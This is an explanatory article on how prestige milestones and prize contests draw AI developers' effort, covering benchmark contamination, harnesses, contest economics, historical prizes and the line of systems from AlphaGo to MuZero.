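# Prestige milestones and prize challenges in AI: how they draw developers' effort and what the wins show

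## What are prestige milestones and prize challenges, and what can a win show?

In artificial intelligence (AI), a prestige milestone is a target that the general public can understand and that brings recognition to the first developer to reach it, with or without money. Examples include defeating a champion at the board game Go and earning a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for secondary-school pupils. A prize challenge is a contest with published rules and a reward for reaching a stated score or ranking first. AI developers have repeatedly devoted large teams and vast computing power to such targets, and each win has encouraged people to infer that a machine able to do this must be able to do much else.

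Prestige milestones and prize challenges both differ from ordinary benchmarks, which researchers routinely use to measure AI systems. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, describes a benchmark as a set of test inputs with known right answers, which anyone can easily rerun under the same conditions. Benchmark results are mainly for other researchers, and a team that does well gets a good score in a results table. A benchmark has no fixed end, and people keep using it until the leading systems all score near the top. A prestige milestone is aimed at the public and ends abruptly, because the second team to beat a champion gets little attention. A prize challenge ends when its rules say it does, either on a closing date or when a team reaches a threshold score. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), writing from the contest platform Kaggle in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold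 Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, define a competition as a task with an objective scoring function that independent teams attempt in parallel within a limited period. The organiser therefore gets work from the losing teams as well as the winner.

One test can fill all these roles. Chollet published ARC, a collection of visual puzzles on coloured grids, as a benchmark in 2019. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a Kaggle contest with a $20,000 prize pool followed in 2020, and another with over $1 million in 2024. By 2025, four leading AI companies were reporting ARC scores in the documents released with their new models.

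### What goes into a score

Some of the systems that reach these targets are specialist systems built for a single contest. Others are general-purpose models trained for many kinds of task, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Both kinds may get much of their skill from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions or answers and an algorithm adjusts it towards those that score well. This is called self-play when the system practises against versions of itself.

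Developers also put effort into how a model answers during the test. Test-time compute, the computation spent on a problem during the test rather than in training, varies widely. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that on one ARC puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote 96 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons at greater length, wrote 138,000. Developers can also improve the harness, the software around a model that feeds it the task, stores its notes and carries out its actions. Chollet and colleagues verified a harness from the start-up Poetiq that raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder edition of the puzzles, while the cost rose from $0.81 to $31 per puzzle. A reader who sees only the model's name and the 54% can't tell that the model scored 31% without the harness.

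Organisers use a held-out test, a set of problems that developers do not see until the evaluation, to stop developers preparing for the exact questions. This fails if the test is contaminated, meaning that the training data include the test problems or material similar enough to make them easier. Contamination is hard to rule out because language models learn from an enormous amount of text. Sculley and colleagues found detailed knowledge of standard Kaggle test sets in every major language model they tried. They would treat a test as leaked once its questions have been posted online or sent over the internet to a company's model.

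A developer can also raise a model's score without any leak of test questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call it "training on the test task" when developers use knowledge of a test's form, but not its questions, during training. For example, a developer might train a model on many multiple-choice questions before a multiple-choice exam. The researchers do not consider this malpractice and think it is probably unavoidable, but it makes two models' scores hard to compare.

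Behind all of this stands Goodhart's law. As *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. Marilyn Strathern later gave the point its familiar wording, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. A test score is informative so long as it rises and falls with the ability behind it, and direct work on the score loosens that link. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) draws on a taxonomy by Manheim and Garrabrant with four kinds of failure:

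- regressional: whoever picks the highest scorer also picks some luck;
- extremal: the link between score and ability holds in the ordinary range and breaks at the far end;
- causal: someone raises the score by a route that does not pass through the ability;
- adversarial: someone games the measure on purpose.

Only the last of these requires bad faith. A team that tries many versions of its system and keeps the one that does best on the test has let the test shape the system. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this effect adaptive overfitting.

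### Why a machine's win is harder to read than a person's

Chollet argues that we can safely infer intelligence from high-level chess play in a person but not in a machine. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it using a general capacity that would also serve for other things. A machine's developer can instead build in knowledge of the task or supply practically unlimited training data, so the intelligence on display may be the developer's. Chollet therefore proposes looking for developer-aware generalisation, the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has met before.

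A jump in score could have at least three causes. The system may have better general ability, which would show on many kinds of tasks. The developer may have worked on the whole domain, for example by training on all kinds of mathematics, which should make the system better at mathematics but not necessarily at anything else. Or the gain may come from target-specific adaptation, meaning training data, instructions or tools made for one test. Most wins probably mix these, in proportions that have to be worked out for each case.

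The line between domain work and adaptation depends on how broadly one defines the domain. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a test made of small video games without instructions. Its rules are meant to discount preparation that builds knowledge of particular published games into an agent, and also preparation for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, such as training an agent on masses of artificial look-alikes. A developer could call the second kind domain work, but hardly anyone needs a machine that is good at ARC-AGI-3 games, whereas people do have uses for one that is good at mathematics or at working out the structure of proteins. Chollet grants that performance on a task is a good measure when the task is what one wants done, so a narrow win can still be valuable.

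### Five checks

Five kinds of evidence help to separate these origins, though each has gaps: a matched run without the target-specific adaptation, results on fresh problems of the same kind, results on related tasks that nobody aimed at, outsiders matching the win with an untargeted model, and later use of the methods.

In a **matched run without the adaptation**, testers run the same system on the same problems with its special parts removed. The ARC Prize Foundation compared Claude Opus 4.6, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, with and without a handcrafted harness. In a variant of one game, TR87, the model scored 0.0% alone and 97.1% with the harness, while in another, BP35, it scored 0.0% both ways. The foundation concludes from the TR87 result that the model had no trouble perceiving the game or sending its moves. The harness made the difference in TR87, but the comparison doesn't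 show whether it supplied a strategy or let the model use an ability it already had.

Often nobody can remove the adaptation, because it is part of the model's training. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues instead gave it to every model they compared. Among 56 language models, they first found that, for equal training computation, those trained after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, and by 19 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. After they gave every model the same extra training on relevant examples, the newer models' lead fell to about half a point on each test, too little to distinguish from chance.

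In a follow-up, *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on the test questions themselves, supplying one correct answer and using the model's own majority vote for the rest. Models specially trained for mathematics had led their common base model by 27 points on average, but the lead almost vanished after this extra training. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had been trained on a stronger model's outputs, still had a lead, so the method can also detect gains that go beyond familiarity with the task. The method cannot show that a vanished gap was worthless, because a user who runs the models without the extra training still gets better answers from the specialized ones.

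Testing a system on new problems of the same kind rules out the possibility that it has memorised the answers, and the new results do not always discredit the old ones. Sculley and colleagues cite work by Recht and others, who collected new photographs for ImageNet, a widely used image-recognition benchmark. The models ranked nearly the same on the new pictures as on the old, even though the old ones had been reused for years. Kaggle contests showed a similar agreement between scores on the public leaderboard and on private data. However, a ranking can stay stable even if every model scores lower. New problems also don't reveal whether a system was trained on similar ones. Chollet and colleagues argue that a developer can overfit even a private test if its tasks resemble the public ones closely enough and the model has seen enough of that kind.

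**Carry-over to related tasks.** The clearest evidence on whether improvement carries over to tasks outside the target comes from an experiment that targeted benchmarks deliberately. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports on models trained on web text selected for its similarity to chosen benchmarks. A model trained on text matched to ten standard benchmarks averaged 66.5 on those ten, against 64.8 for a model trained on text from a widely used general filter. On a separate group of 39 benchmarks, the targeted model scored lower, at 44.2 against 46.3. Targeting a single benchmark gave a more lopsided result. In a smaller run, a model trained on text matched to HellaSwag, a test of common sense, had the best HellaSwag score but scored only 28.7 on MMLU, where guessing gives 25. The model that targeted all ten benchmarks scored 48.9 on MMLU.

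But the same experiment also shows that targeted effort can carry over to other tasks if the targets are varied enough. Text selected to match the 39 varied benchmarks produced a model that scored 65.0 on the ten benchmarks that had not been targeted, slightly above the general filter. The check depends on who chooses the related tasks, because a developer can choose tasks close to the target where a sceptic would choose distant ones. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue in *On the Measure of a Model* that abstract intelligence tests such as ARC fail to predict performance on practical work like summarising or coding, and that evaluators should ask for breadth across tasks instead.

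**Outsiders with an untargeted model.** If another group reaches the same score with a general-purpose model and no special preparation, the target evidently did not require a system built for it. But a match two years later shows what general models can do by then, and the target will have become famous and spread through everyone's training data. It is also hard to confirm that a model was not trained for the target. When Chollet and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, their instructions did not mention ARC or its colours and gave the grids as numbers, yet the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)", which matches ARC's colour code. They infer that ARC material was well represented in its training, but they could not determine whether Google had included it on purpose. An outside group's failure is also weak evidence that the target requires a purpose-built system, since the group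 may just lack money.

**Later use of the methods.** A win may matter most for the methods its builders invented along the way. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how chain-of-thought, the practice of having a model write out its reasoning step by step, began as an outside harness around the language model GPT-3, moved into OpenAI's internal work and came to market in the o1 model. A method can spread like this even if the system that first used it never does anything else. Later use is therefore evidence of the research's value, but weak evidence of the winning system's ability. It also takes years to appear and doesn't show whether someone would have found the method anyway.

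### An invented example

As a made-up example, a developer announces a win on a famous test. The old system scored 35 out of 100 and the new one scores 75, a gain of 40 points. Without the special training data and tools, the new system scores 65, a gain of 30. On related tasks that nobody aimed at, the old system scored 50 and the new one scores 62, a gain of 12.

It follows that the adaptation adds 10 points to the new system's score on this test, that the system would have improved a good deal without it, and that the improvement extends beyond the target. But if the test has only 30 questions, 10 points is three questions, and a second run might well give a different result.

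The 30 points may come from heavy training on the whole domain, so we cannot conclude that three quarters of the gain is general ability. We also cannot subtract 12 from 30 and call the remaining 18 "domain work", because points on different tests are not equivalent. The related tasks may just be harder to improve on.

Even the 10 points are less solid than they look. Suppose the developer adds the same adaptation to the old system:

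| | Without the adaptation | With the adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 35 | 55 |
| New system | 65 | 75 |

The adaptation adds 20 points to the old system's score and 10 to the new one's, perhaps because the new system can do part of the tools' work itself. The adaptation therefore accounts for half of the 40-point gain if it is counted first and a quarter if it is counted last, and both ways of counting are valid.

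The 12-point gain on the related tasks should be compared with the gain of a sister model from the same developer and generation that had no work done on the target. If the sister model also gained 12 points, the campaign for the famous test had no visible effect on the related tasks. If it gained 4, the campaign might explain the other 8. Finally, if the target's questions were public before training, contamination could account for some or all of the 30 points that remained after the matched run, and only testing with fresh questions would reveal it.

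## How do prizes and public contests draw research effort?

Economists often explain the pull of a prize with a model that Gordon Tullock published in 1980. Several entrants compete for one prize, none gets its spending refunded, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total spent. Sheremeta (2014), in *Behavior in Contests*, sets out the simplest version, in which the entrants are identical and risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their average gain or loss.

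Call the prize V, the number of entrants n, one entrant's spending x and its rivals' combined spending R. The entrant expects to gain V·x/(x + R) − x. One more dollar raises its expected winnings by V·R/(x + R)², and it should go on spending until that figure falls to one dollar. Identical entrants all stop at the same point, so R equals (n − 1)x, and the solution is:

- each entrant spends (n − 1)V/n²;
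- all of them together spend (n − 1)V/n.

Suppose that ten teams compete for $5 million, the top award in the AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize. Each spends $450,000, for a total of $4.5 million. A one-in-ten chance of winning $5 million is worth $500,000, so each team expects a profit of only $50,000. If one team spent $300,000 while the others still spent $450,000, its next dollar would add about $1.07 to its expected winnings, so it would do better to spend more.

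| Entrants | Each spends | All spend |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.25 million | $2.5 million |
| 5 | $0.8 million | $4 million |
| 10 | $0.45 million | $4.5 million |
| 100 | about $0.05 million | $4.95 million |

Each new entrant leads the others to put in less effort, but the total cost of everyone's effort still rises slowly towards the prize money. It never reaches that amount, because otherwise entrants who knew their real chances would together be spending more than the prize was worth to them.

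### Why teams spend more than the purse

In practice, contestants often spend more in total than the prize is worth. The Ansari X Prize offered $10 million for a private crewed spaceflight, and a team backed by Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen won it in 2004. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) reports that the 26 teams spent more than $100 million between them. Under the simple model, they would have spent $9.6 million.

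The gap may exist because the teams were competing for more than the prize money. Sheremeta adds a term W for whatever else winning is worth, which changes predicted total spending to (n − 1)(V + W)/n. For 26 teams to spend $100 million, W has to be about $94 million. This figure is rough because the teams were far from identical, but winning was certainly worth something beyond the prize. Shortly before the prize flights, Richard Branson's Virgin Group had agreed to license the eventual winner's technology for space tourism.

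The other possible explanation is over-optimism. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2025) models entrants who each believe that their own effort counts for λ times what it really does. Each then spends λ(n − 1)V/(λ + n − 1)². If each of the ten teams in the $5 million contest thinks its dollar is worth two of any other team's, it puts its chance of winning at 18% instead of 10% and spends $0.74 million, for a total of $7.4 million, well above the prize.

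Greater confidence raises spending only up to a point. A team that feels nearly sure of winning sees little reason to spend more, so beyond a certain level (λ = n − 1), greater confidence lowers everyone's effort. With 26 entrants, total spending peaks at $65 million, when every team believes it has a 50% chance of winning. Even that implausible level of confidence explains only part of the $100 million the X Prize teams spent, at least in the simplest version of the model.

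Experiments with small sums of money suggest that people overspend in contests partly because they enjoy winning and partly by mistake. Across 30 experiments that Sheremeta surveyed, participants typically spent 72% more than the model predicts. In one of his own, groups of four competed repeatedly for a prize of 120 units and then once for a prize worth nothing, knowing that they would still have to pay for their bids. More than 40% bid anyway, and those who did tended to have bid more for the real prize too. In another, the model predicted bids of 22.5, but participants averaged 29.3 when Sheremeta capped bids at 60 and 21.0 when he capped them at 40. Neither cap should have affected someone who had worked out the best bid, so some of the overspending was probably guesswork. It is unclear how far these results apply to a company with a finance department.

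### Medals and money

Better evidence on the value of recognition comes from real inventors, and much of it concerns farm machinery. Brunt and colleagues studied competitions held at the Royal Agricultural Society of England's shows between 1839 and 1939, which attracted 15,032 entries and led to 1,986 awards. Because the society announced its prizes a year ahead, the researchers could compare entries within one category of machinery between years when the society offered more and years when it offered less.

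Doubling the cash on offer was associated with 7% more entries, and each additional medal with 12% more. A gold medal, the society's highest honour, was associated with 53% more. The gold-medal figure is less certain than the others because the society tended to offer extra cash in the same categories. When the researchers controlled for cash, they could no longer distinguish the gold-medal effect from zero in their main comparison, but it reappeared when they also controlled for the previous year's total entries.

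The amount of cash seems to have mattered less than the chance of winning something. When the society doubled the number of cash awards without changing their average value, entries rose by 23%, whereas raising the average value did not attract more. The typical cash prize covered about a third of the sale price of a single machine, and manufacturers complained in 1848 that even the winners lost money. But winners could show customers the society's endorsement, so in Tullock's terms V was small and W was large.

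The researchers also counted patents, because a crowded show doesn't prove that anyone invented more. They found no detectable effect over the whole century, but they did find one from 1856 to 1872, when the society worked through three groups of machinery on a fixed timetable. In those years, an additional medal was associated with 8% more patents in its category, and with 18% more patents that their owners later paid £50 to renew. This period provides the fairest test because the society could not steer its prizes towards fields that were already booming.

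In the 2011 paper, the researchers reject the idea that the medals simply pulled inventors away from other work, because they found that repeat entrants were no more likely to change category when a prize was on offer. In the abstract of the later version, Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2012) are more cautious and accept that redirected effort explains part of the increase. Inventors may also have held work back until a prize year.

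Evidence from the Royal Society of Arts is less encouraging. *Prestige and Profit* matches several thousand of the society's prizes from 1750 to 1850 with patent records, and reports that people with commercially valuable inventions usually patented them and ignored the prizes. But the society at first refused to reward patented inventions, so inventors had to choose. The agricultural society allowed both, which may be why it attracted inventors with something to sell. Some of its prizes still failed. In 1852 it offered £1,000 for a home-produced fertiliser to replace Peruvian guano at about £5 a ton, and nobody ever won, according to Nesta, a British innovation foundation.

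### What more rivals do

In Tullock's model, each new entrant discourages the others, although organisers usually want as many entrants as they can get. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, measured this effect on TopCoder, a platform where programmers compete to solve problems in 75 minutes. TopCoder split entrants into "rooms" of at most 20 people, who competed directly with one another. Some people who signed up didn't appear, so the number of competitors varied between rooms working on the same problem, mostly from 15 to 20. The researchers compared 9,661 of these room contests across 645 problems, adjusting for the skill of the people in each room.

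Each extra competitor lowered the average score of 283 by about 4.6 points. The result was much the same in contests without cash prizes. The direction of the effect fits Tullock's model, but its size doesn't test the model because scores are an imperfect measure of effort.

The best score in the room fell by 0.9 points per extra competitor, too little to distinguish from no change. Having more competitors makes an exceptional attempt more likely, which roughly cancelled out the loss of effort. The top score fell by about 5.5 points per extra competitor on problems from a single field, such as geometry, where programmers already know the standard approach, but rose by about 2 on problems that combined several fields. An organiser who wants one outstanding answer to a problem that nobody knows how to approach should therefore admit many competitors, while a few may do better on routine work.

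Strong entrants might respond to more competition differently from everyone else. *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers* corrects an earlier theory and shows that some highly expert entrants may work harder as more people enter, because their best rival is likely to be stronger. Boudreau and colleagues saw no sign of this in their data, where scores near the top of the distribution fell more than those in the middle. They warn that the points system could produce that pattern, since a score already close to zero has little room to fall.

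### The Grand Challenges and the Netflix Prize

Two computing contests from the 2000s both attracted a great deal of talent, and their winning systems had very different afterlives.

DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, offered $1 million in 2004 for a vehicle that could drive itself along a desert course of about 140 miles. Fifteen vehicles started and none finished. The best, from Carnegie Mellon University, covered a little over seven miles. DARPA doubled the prize and ran the race again in October 2005. Five vehicles completed that 132-mile course, and Stanford University's car, Stanley, won in just under seven hours.

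Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, started Google's self-driving car project in 2009. He recruited veterans of the races, including Chris Urmson from Carnegie Mellon, and the project later became the driverless-taxi company Waymo. Another entrant, David Hall, developed a spinning laser scanner that his company, Velodyne, sold to other teams and then to the car industry.

The rules help explain why so much survived. A team had to build a whole vehicle that could sense the ground, plan a path and steer, on a route it received only about two hours before the start. Nobody could finish by perfecting one component or memorising the road, so most of what a team learned was useful to anyone else building a self-driving car. The desert had no traffic, so DARPA had to hold a third contest in 2007 to get cars driving among other cars. The industry grew out of the whole series of contests and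 the years of further work that Google paid for.

In 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, offered a $1 million prize for software that would predict customers' film ratings with 10% less error than its own system. According to Boudreau and colleagues, 5,169 individuals and teams submitted entries. The winning team passed the 10% mark in 2009 by blending the predictions of hundreds of separate models, but Netflix never put that blend into service.

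In a 2012 post on Netflix's technology blog, engineers Xavier Amatriain and Justin Basilico explained that the extra accuracy did not seem to justify the engineering work needed to run the winning system. Netflix had also moved from posting discs to streaming, where it could see what people watched and relied less on their star ratings. Prediction error had been a reasonable stand-in for good recommendations when the contest began, but by the end teams were competing over hundredths of a percentage point that no customer would have noticed.

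The Netflix Prize did give the company methods it could use. An interim winner in 2007 had combined 107 methods for an improvement of 8.43%, and Netflix adapted the two strongest to its much larger store of ratings and put them to use. Netflix therefore got most of its practical benefit well before anyone won the million dollars for reaching 10%, and the remaining improvement brought publicity but little else the company could use.

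### Where the model fits AI laboratories poorly

ML Contests, a website that tracks machine-learning contests, counted more than 400 in 2024, with over $22 million in prizes. Tullock's model suits many of these reasonably well, since they have a stated prize, a deadline and many entrants. It is a poorer guide to the few big laboratories that pursue prestige milestones.

In the simplest version of Santos-Pinto and Sekeris's model, over-optimism can push total spending above the value of the prize only if there are more than four entrants. If three laboratories together spent ten times the prize money on a target, this kind of over-optimism could not explain it, and they would probably have valued something besides the money.

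But outsiders can seldom make this calculation, because laboratories rarely disclose what they spend on a particular target. It was possible for the X Prize only because someone had an estimate of the teams' budgets. For a general-purpose model, even full accounts might not show how much a laboratory spent on a contest. Tullock's entrants lose whatever they spend, whereas a laboratory that trains a model to be better at mathematics can enter it for an olympiad and also sell it. The share of the training cost attributed to the contest then depends partly on how the laboratory does its accounting.

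A company that tries its model on a famous test in private can also publish a good result and keep quiet about a bad one. In the 2004 desert race, by contrast, all fifteen vehicles broke down, crashed or got stuck in front of reporters. Private testing makes an attempt less risky, because a failure doesn't hurt the company's reputation, but it hides how many laboratories tried. If five try and one announces a win, the public sees one attempt and one success, and can't tell how much effort the target drew.

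## What did AlphaGo's win lead to?

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. IBM had equipped it with 480 custom chips that could only analyse chess, and its programmers, with help from grandmasters, wrote the formula that rated each position. Almost everything in Deep Blue was built specifically for chess. It could not play any other game, and IBM retired it after the match.

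That approach did not work for Go. A Go player has about 250 legal moves at each turn and a game lasts about 150 turns, compared with 35 moves and 80 turns in chess. Nobody had written a good formula for rating a Go position, either. DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought in 2014, built AlphaGo to learn its judgement from examples and practice. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how it worked.

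### How AlphaGo chose a move

DeepMind began with a policy network, a neural network that takes a board position and gives each legal move a probability. It learned to imitate human moves using 30 million positions from games on an online Go server. On positions held back from training, it picked the human expert's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best network from any other group. DeepMind also trained a cruder policy that picked the expert's move only 24% of the time but ran 1,500 times as fast.

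A copy of the policy network then improved through self-play. Training made the moves it had played more likely after a win and less likely after a loss. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80% of games. It won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, without looking ahead. An earlier network trained only on human moves had won 11% of its games against Pachi.

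The next component was a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position. DeepMind first trained it on complete human games, and it memorised them, because neighbouring positions in a game are almost identical and share one result. Its error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then generated 30 million games with the self-play network and trained the value network on a single position from each. The two errors became 0.226 and 0.234, so the network was no longer relying on memorised games.

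During a match, AlphaGo combined these parts in a tree search, which explores possible continuations from the position on the board. Each simulated line of play repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

where s is a position, a is a move, and

- Q(s, a) is the average result of the simulations that have tried the move so far;
- P(s, a) is the probability that the policy network gives the move;
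- N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried the move, and N(s) is the total for all moves from that position;
- c is a constant that sets how much the search explores.

AlphaGo rates the position at the end of the line in two ways, by using the value network and by playing the game out with the fast policy. It averages the two ratings and uses the result to update Q for every move along the line. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often.

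Suppose c is 1, a loss counts as −1 and a win as +1, and the search has run 100 simulations. It has tried move A 60 times with an average result of 0.10, and the policy network gives A a probability of 40%. It has tried move B only 9 times, with an average of 0.05 and a probability of 20%. A scores about 0.17 and B scores 0.25, so the search tries B next, even though A has the higher average. If eight more tries leave B's average unchanged, B's score drops just below A's and the search returns to A.

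AlphaGo's search did better when the network that imitated people guided which moves to consider than when the stronger self-play network did. Silver and colleagues suggest that people consider a wider range of promising moves, whereas self-play training concentrates on one best move. Human games therefore still influenced which moves AlphaGo considered.

### The matches

On one machine with 48 processors and 8 graphics chips (GPUs), AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. In October 2015 DeepMind ran it across many machines, with 1,202 processors and 176 GPUs, for a match against the European champion, Fan Hui. AlphaGo won 5–0, becoming the first program to beat a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap. The larger version won 77% of its games against the single-machine version, which was already far ahead of other programs.

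In March 2016 a later version of AlphaGo, running on 48 of Google's own neural-network chips (TPUs), beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in Seoul. Dean (2026) recounts in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game astonished the commentators, and that its engineers put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. That estimate came from the network trained to imitate human players, so the search and the value network had taken AlphaGo well beyond its human examples.

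Dean, who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell University, considers AlphaGo simple in the sense that it combined existing methods on a very large scale, with a lot of careful engineering. Go programs had used tree search since the 2000s, for example. But AlphaGo was much less tied to its game than Deep Blue, because it learned to judge positions through training methods that could be used for other tasks. Over the next four years, DeepMind tested how general those methods were by removing the parts that were specific to Go.

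### Removing the human games

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, learned without any human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, replaced the separate policy and value networks with a single network that produces both move probabilities, p, and a forecast of the result, v. It started with random play, and the search acted as its teacher. For each move in a practice game, the program ran 1,600 simulations, which gave a better set of move probabilities, π, than the network's own. Once the game had ended with result z, the training algorithm adjusted the network to reduce

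(z − v)² − π · log p

plus a small penalty on large network weights. The first term is large when the forecast was wrong, and the second when the network gave little probability to moves that the search preferred. Each improvement in the network made the next search stronger, which gave the network a better teacher.

After three days and 4.9 million practice games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee, using 4 TPUs to the older version's 48. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, but its network design had also changed. When the researchers trained different designs on the same data, a more modern type of network added over 600 points on the Elo scale, where a player with a 200-point lead wins about 75% of the time. Merging AlphaGo's two networks into one added roughly another 600.

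A fairer comparison is with AlphaGo Master, which had the same algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero but also used human games and handcrafted features. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat Master by 89 games to 11, so DeepMind could remove the human knowledge without weakening the player. AlphaGo Zero still needed search. Its Elo rating was 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it just played the move its network rated highest.

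### Removing the Go-specific design

AlphaGo Zero still relied on the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its value, which isn't true in chess. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) stopped using this symmetry and allowed for draws. The resulting algorithm, AlphaZero, used the same settings for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), apart from one that scaled random exploration to the number of legal moves. DeepMind still had to supply each game's rules and a way of representing its board and moves.

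AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and the shogi program Elmo after less than two. It did so quickly because 5,000 TPUs were generating practice games. DeepMind reported one set of matches in the 2017 paper and another in the journal *Science* a year later:

| Game | Opponent | 2017 (100 games each) | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
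| Shogi | Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses | won 91% |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero | 60 wins, 40 losses | won 61% |

Critics objected to the conditions of the first chess match, and the Chessprogramming wiki says AlphaZero may have had better hardware. The second match was ten times as long and included newer versions of Stockfish. AlphaZero won a smaller share of the games but still lost very few, so the conditions of the first match can't explain its whole advantage. The Go result is weaker than it looks because in 2017 AlphaZero played a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days rather than the much stronger one trained for 40 days.

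In his textbook *Learning to Play* (2020), Aske Plaat calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a game-playing system could be both general and strong. The same learning method worked for chess, shogi and Go, but DeepMind trained and tested a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, and each copy could play only that game. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, goes further and describes AlphaZero as able to master any two-player game in which nothing is hidden from either player. That is plausible, but these tests covered only three such games.

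### Removing the rules

AlphaZero needed the rules to work out which position would follow each move it considered. Its successor MuZero, which DeepMind published in 2020, learned to make its own predictions. It predicted only the likely reward, the prospects of winning and which moves looked promising, which was all its search needed. MuZero roughly matched AlphaZero at all three board games and set a new record across a standard collection of 57 Atari video games. Like AlphaZero, it had to train separately for each game.

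This made the method useful for problems where nobody can write down exact rules. But MuZero still relied on a clear score and a great deal of practice, which are easier to get in games than in most real tasks.

### What carried over outside games

Some engineering problems do provide both. When a video service compresses a film, for instance, software must decide how much data to use for each frame, and a computer can measure the result. Dean reports that the MuZero approach improved this process at YouTube by about 4%, and memory allocation on computer chips also by about 4%.

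Other projects adapted AlphaGo's method more heavily to a single problem. AlphaTensor looked for faster ways to multiply matrices, the grids of numbers that neural networks depend on. The schoolbook method needs 8 multiplications for two 2×2 matrices, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with 7. Applying his method twice multiplies two 4×4 matrices with 49. DeepMind turned the search for such shortcuts into a one-player game in which each move uses one multiplication and the aim is to finish in the fewest moves. In 2022 AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 47, but it works only in arithmetic where every number is 0 or 1.

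AlphaDev treated programming as a game too. It built short sorting routines one machine instruction at a time and scored them for correctness and speed. Some of its routines went into a widely used C++ library.

Dean puts the gains from AlphaTensor, AlphaDev and similar specialised projects at 5–30%. She includes AlphaChip, a system for laying out computer chips, although outside researchers have disputed its advantage over conventional software. The percentages measure different things, so they can't be averaged to give AlphaGo's overall effect.

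In all these cases, DeepMind trained a new system with the same method. AlphaGo's skill at Go did not help compress video or sort numbers, so these gains count only as later uses of its methods.

Ten years after the match, Hassabis and Dean disagreed about how far AlphaGo's influence extended. Both count AlphaProof, a system for proving mathematical statements, as part of its legacy, and Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, calls it the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture. Hassabis also includes AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure system, and AlphaEvolve, a coding agent, but Dean sees no sign that either uses AlphaGo's ideas, despite their names.

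The two may partly be talking about different kinds of influence. Hassabis writes that the win in Seoul convinced him the technology was ready for scientific problems, and a company can gain the confidence to start a project without reusing any of its earlier methods. His comparison between AlphaGo searching for moves and AlphaEvolve searching for programs is looser. AlphaEvolve has also found a new way to multiply matrices, so that kind of result did not require AlphaGo's methods. Hassabis writes that Google's latest Gemini models use "some of the techniques" from AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and that the version that reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad took an approach inspired by AlphaGo. Both statements are too vague to check. He also acknowledges that DeepMind's scientific models are "highly specialized".

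### How broad was the skill at Go?

AlphaGo's successors changed how people play Go. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences, then shifted toward variations that professionals had not known. The Korea Herald's *Rivals reunite in Seoul a decade after AlphaGo showdown* (2026) quotes Lee as saying "the core concepts of Go changed". Professionals now routinely train with AI programs.

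The best human players remain well behind AI at Go. In July 2026 the world number one, Shin Jin-seo, played KataGo, a leading open-source program that learned through self-play much as AlphaGo Zero had. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), Shin won 2–1 after months of studying the program, but he started each game with a two-stone handicap in his favour. Before the match, he said that beating AI in an even game was currently impossible, according to International Business Times Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* (2026).

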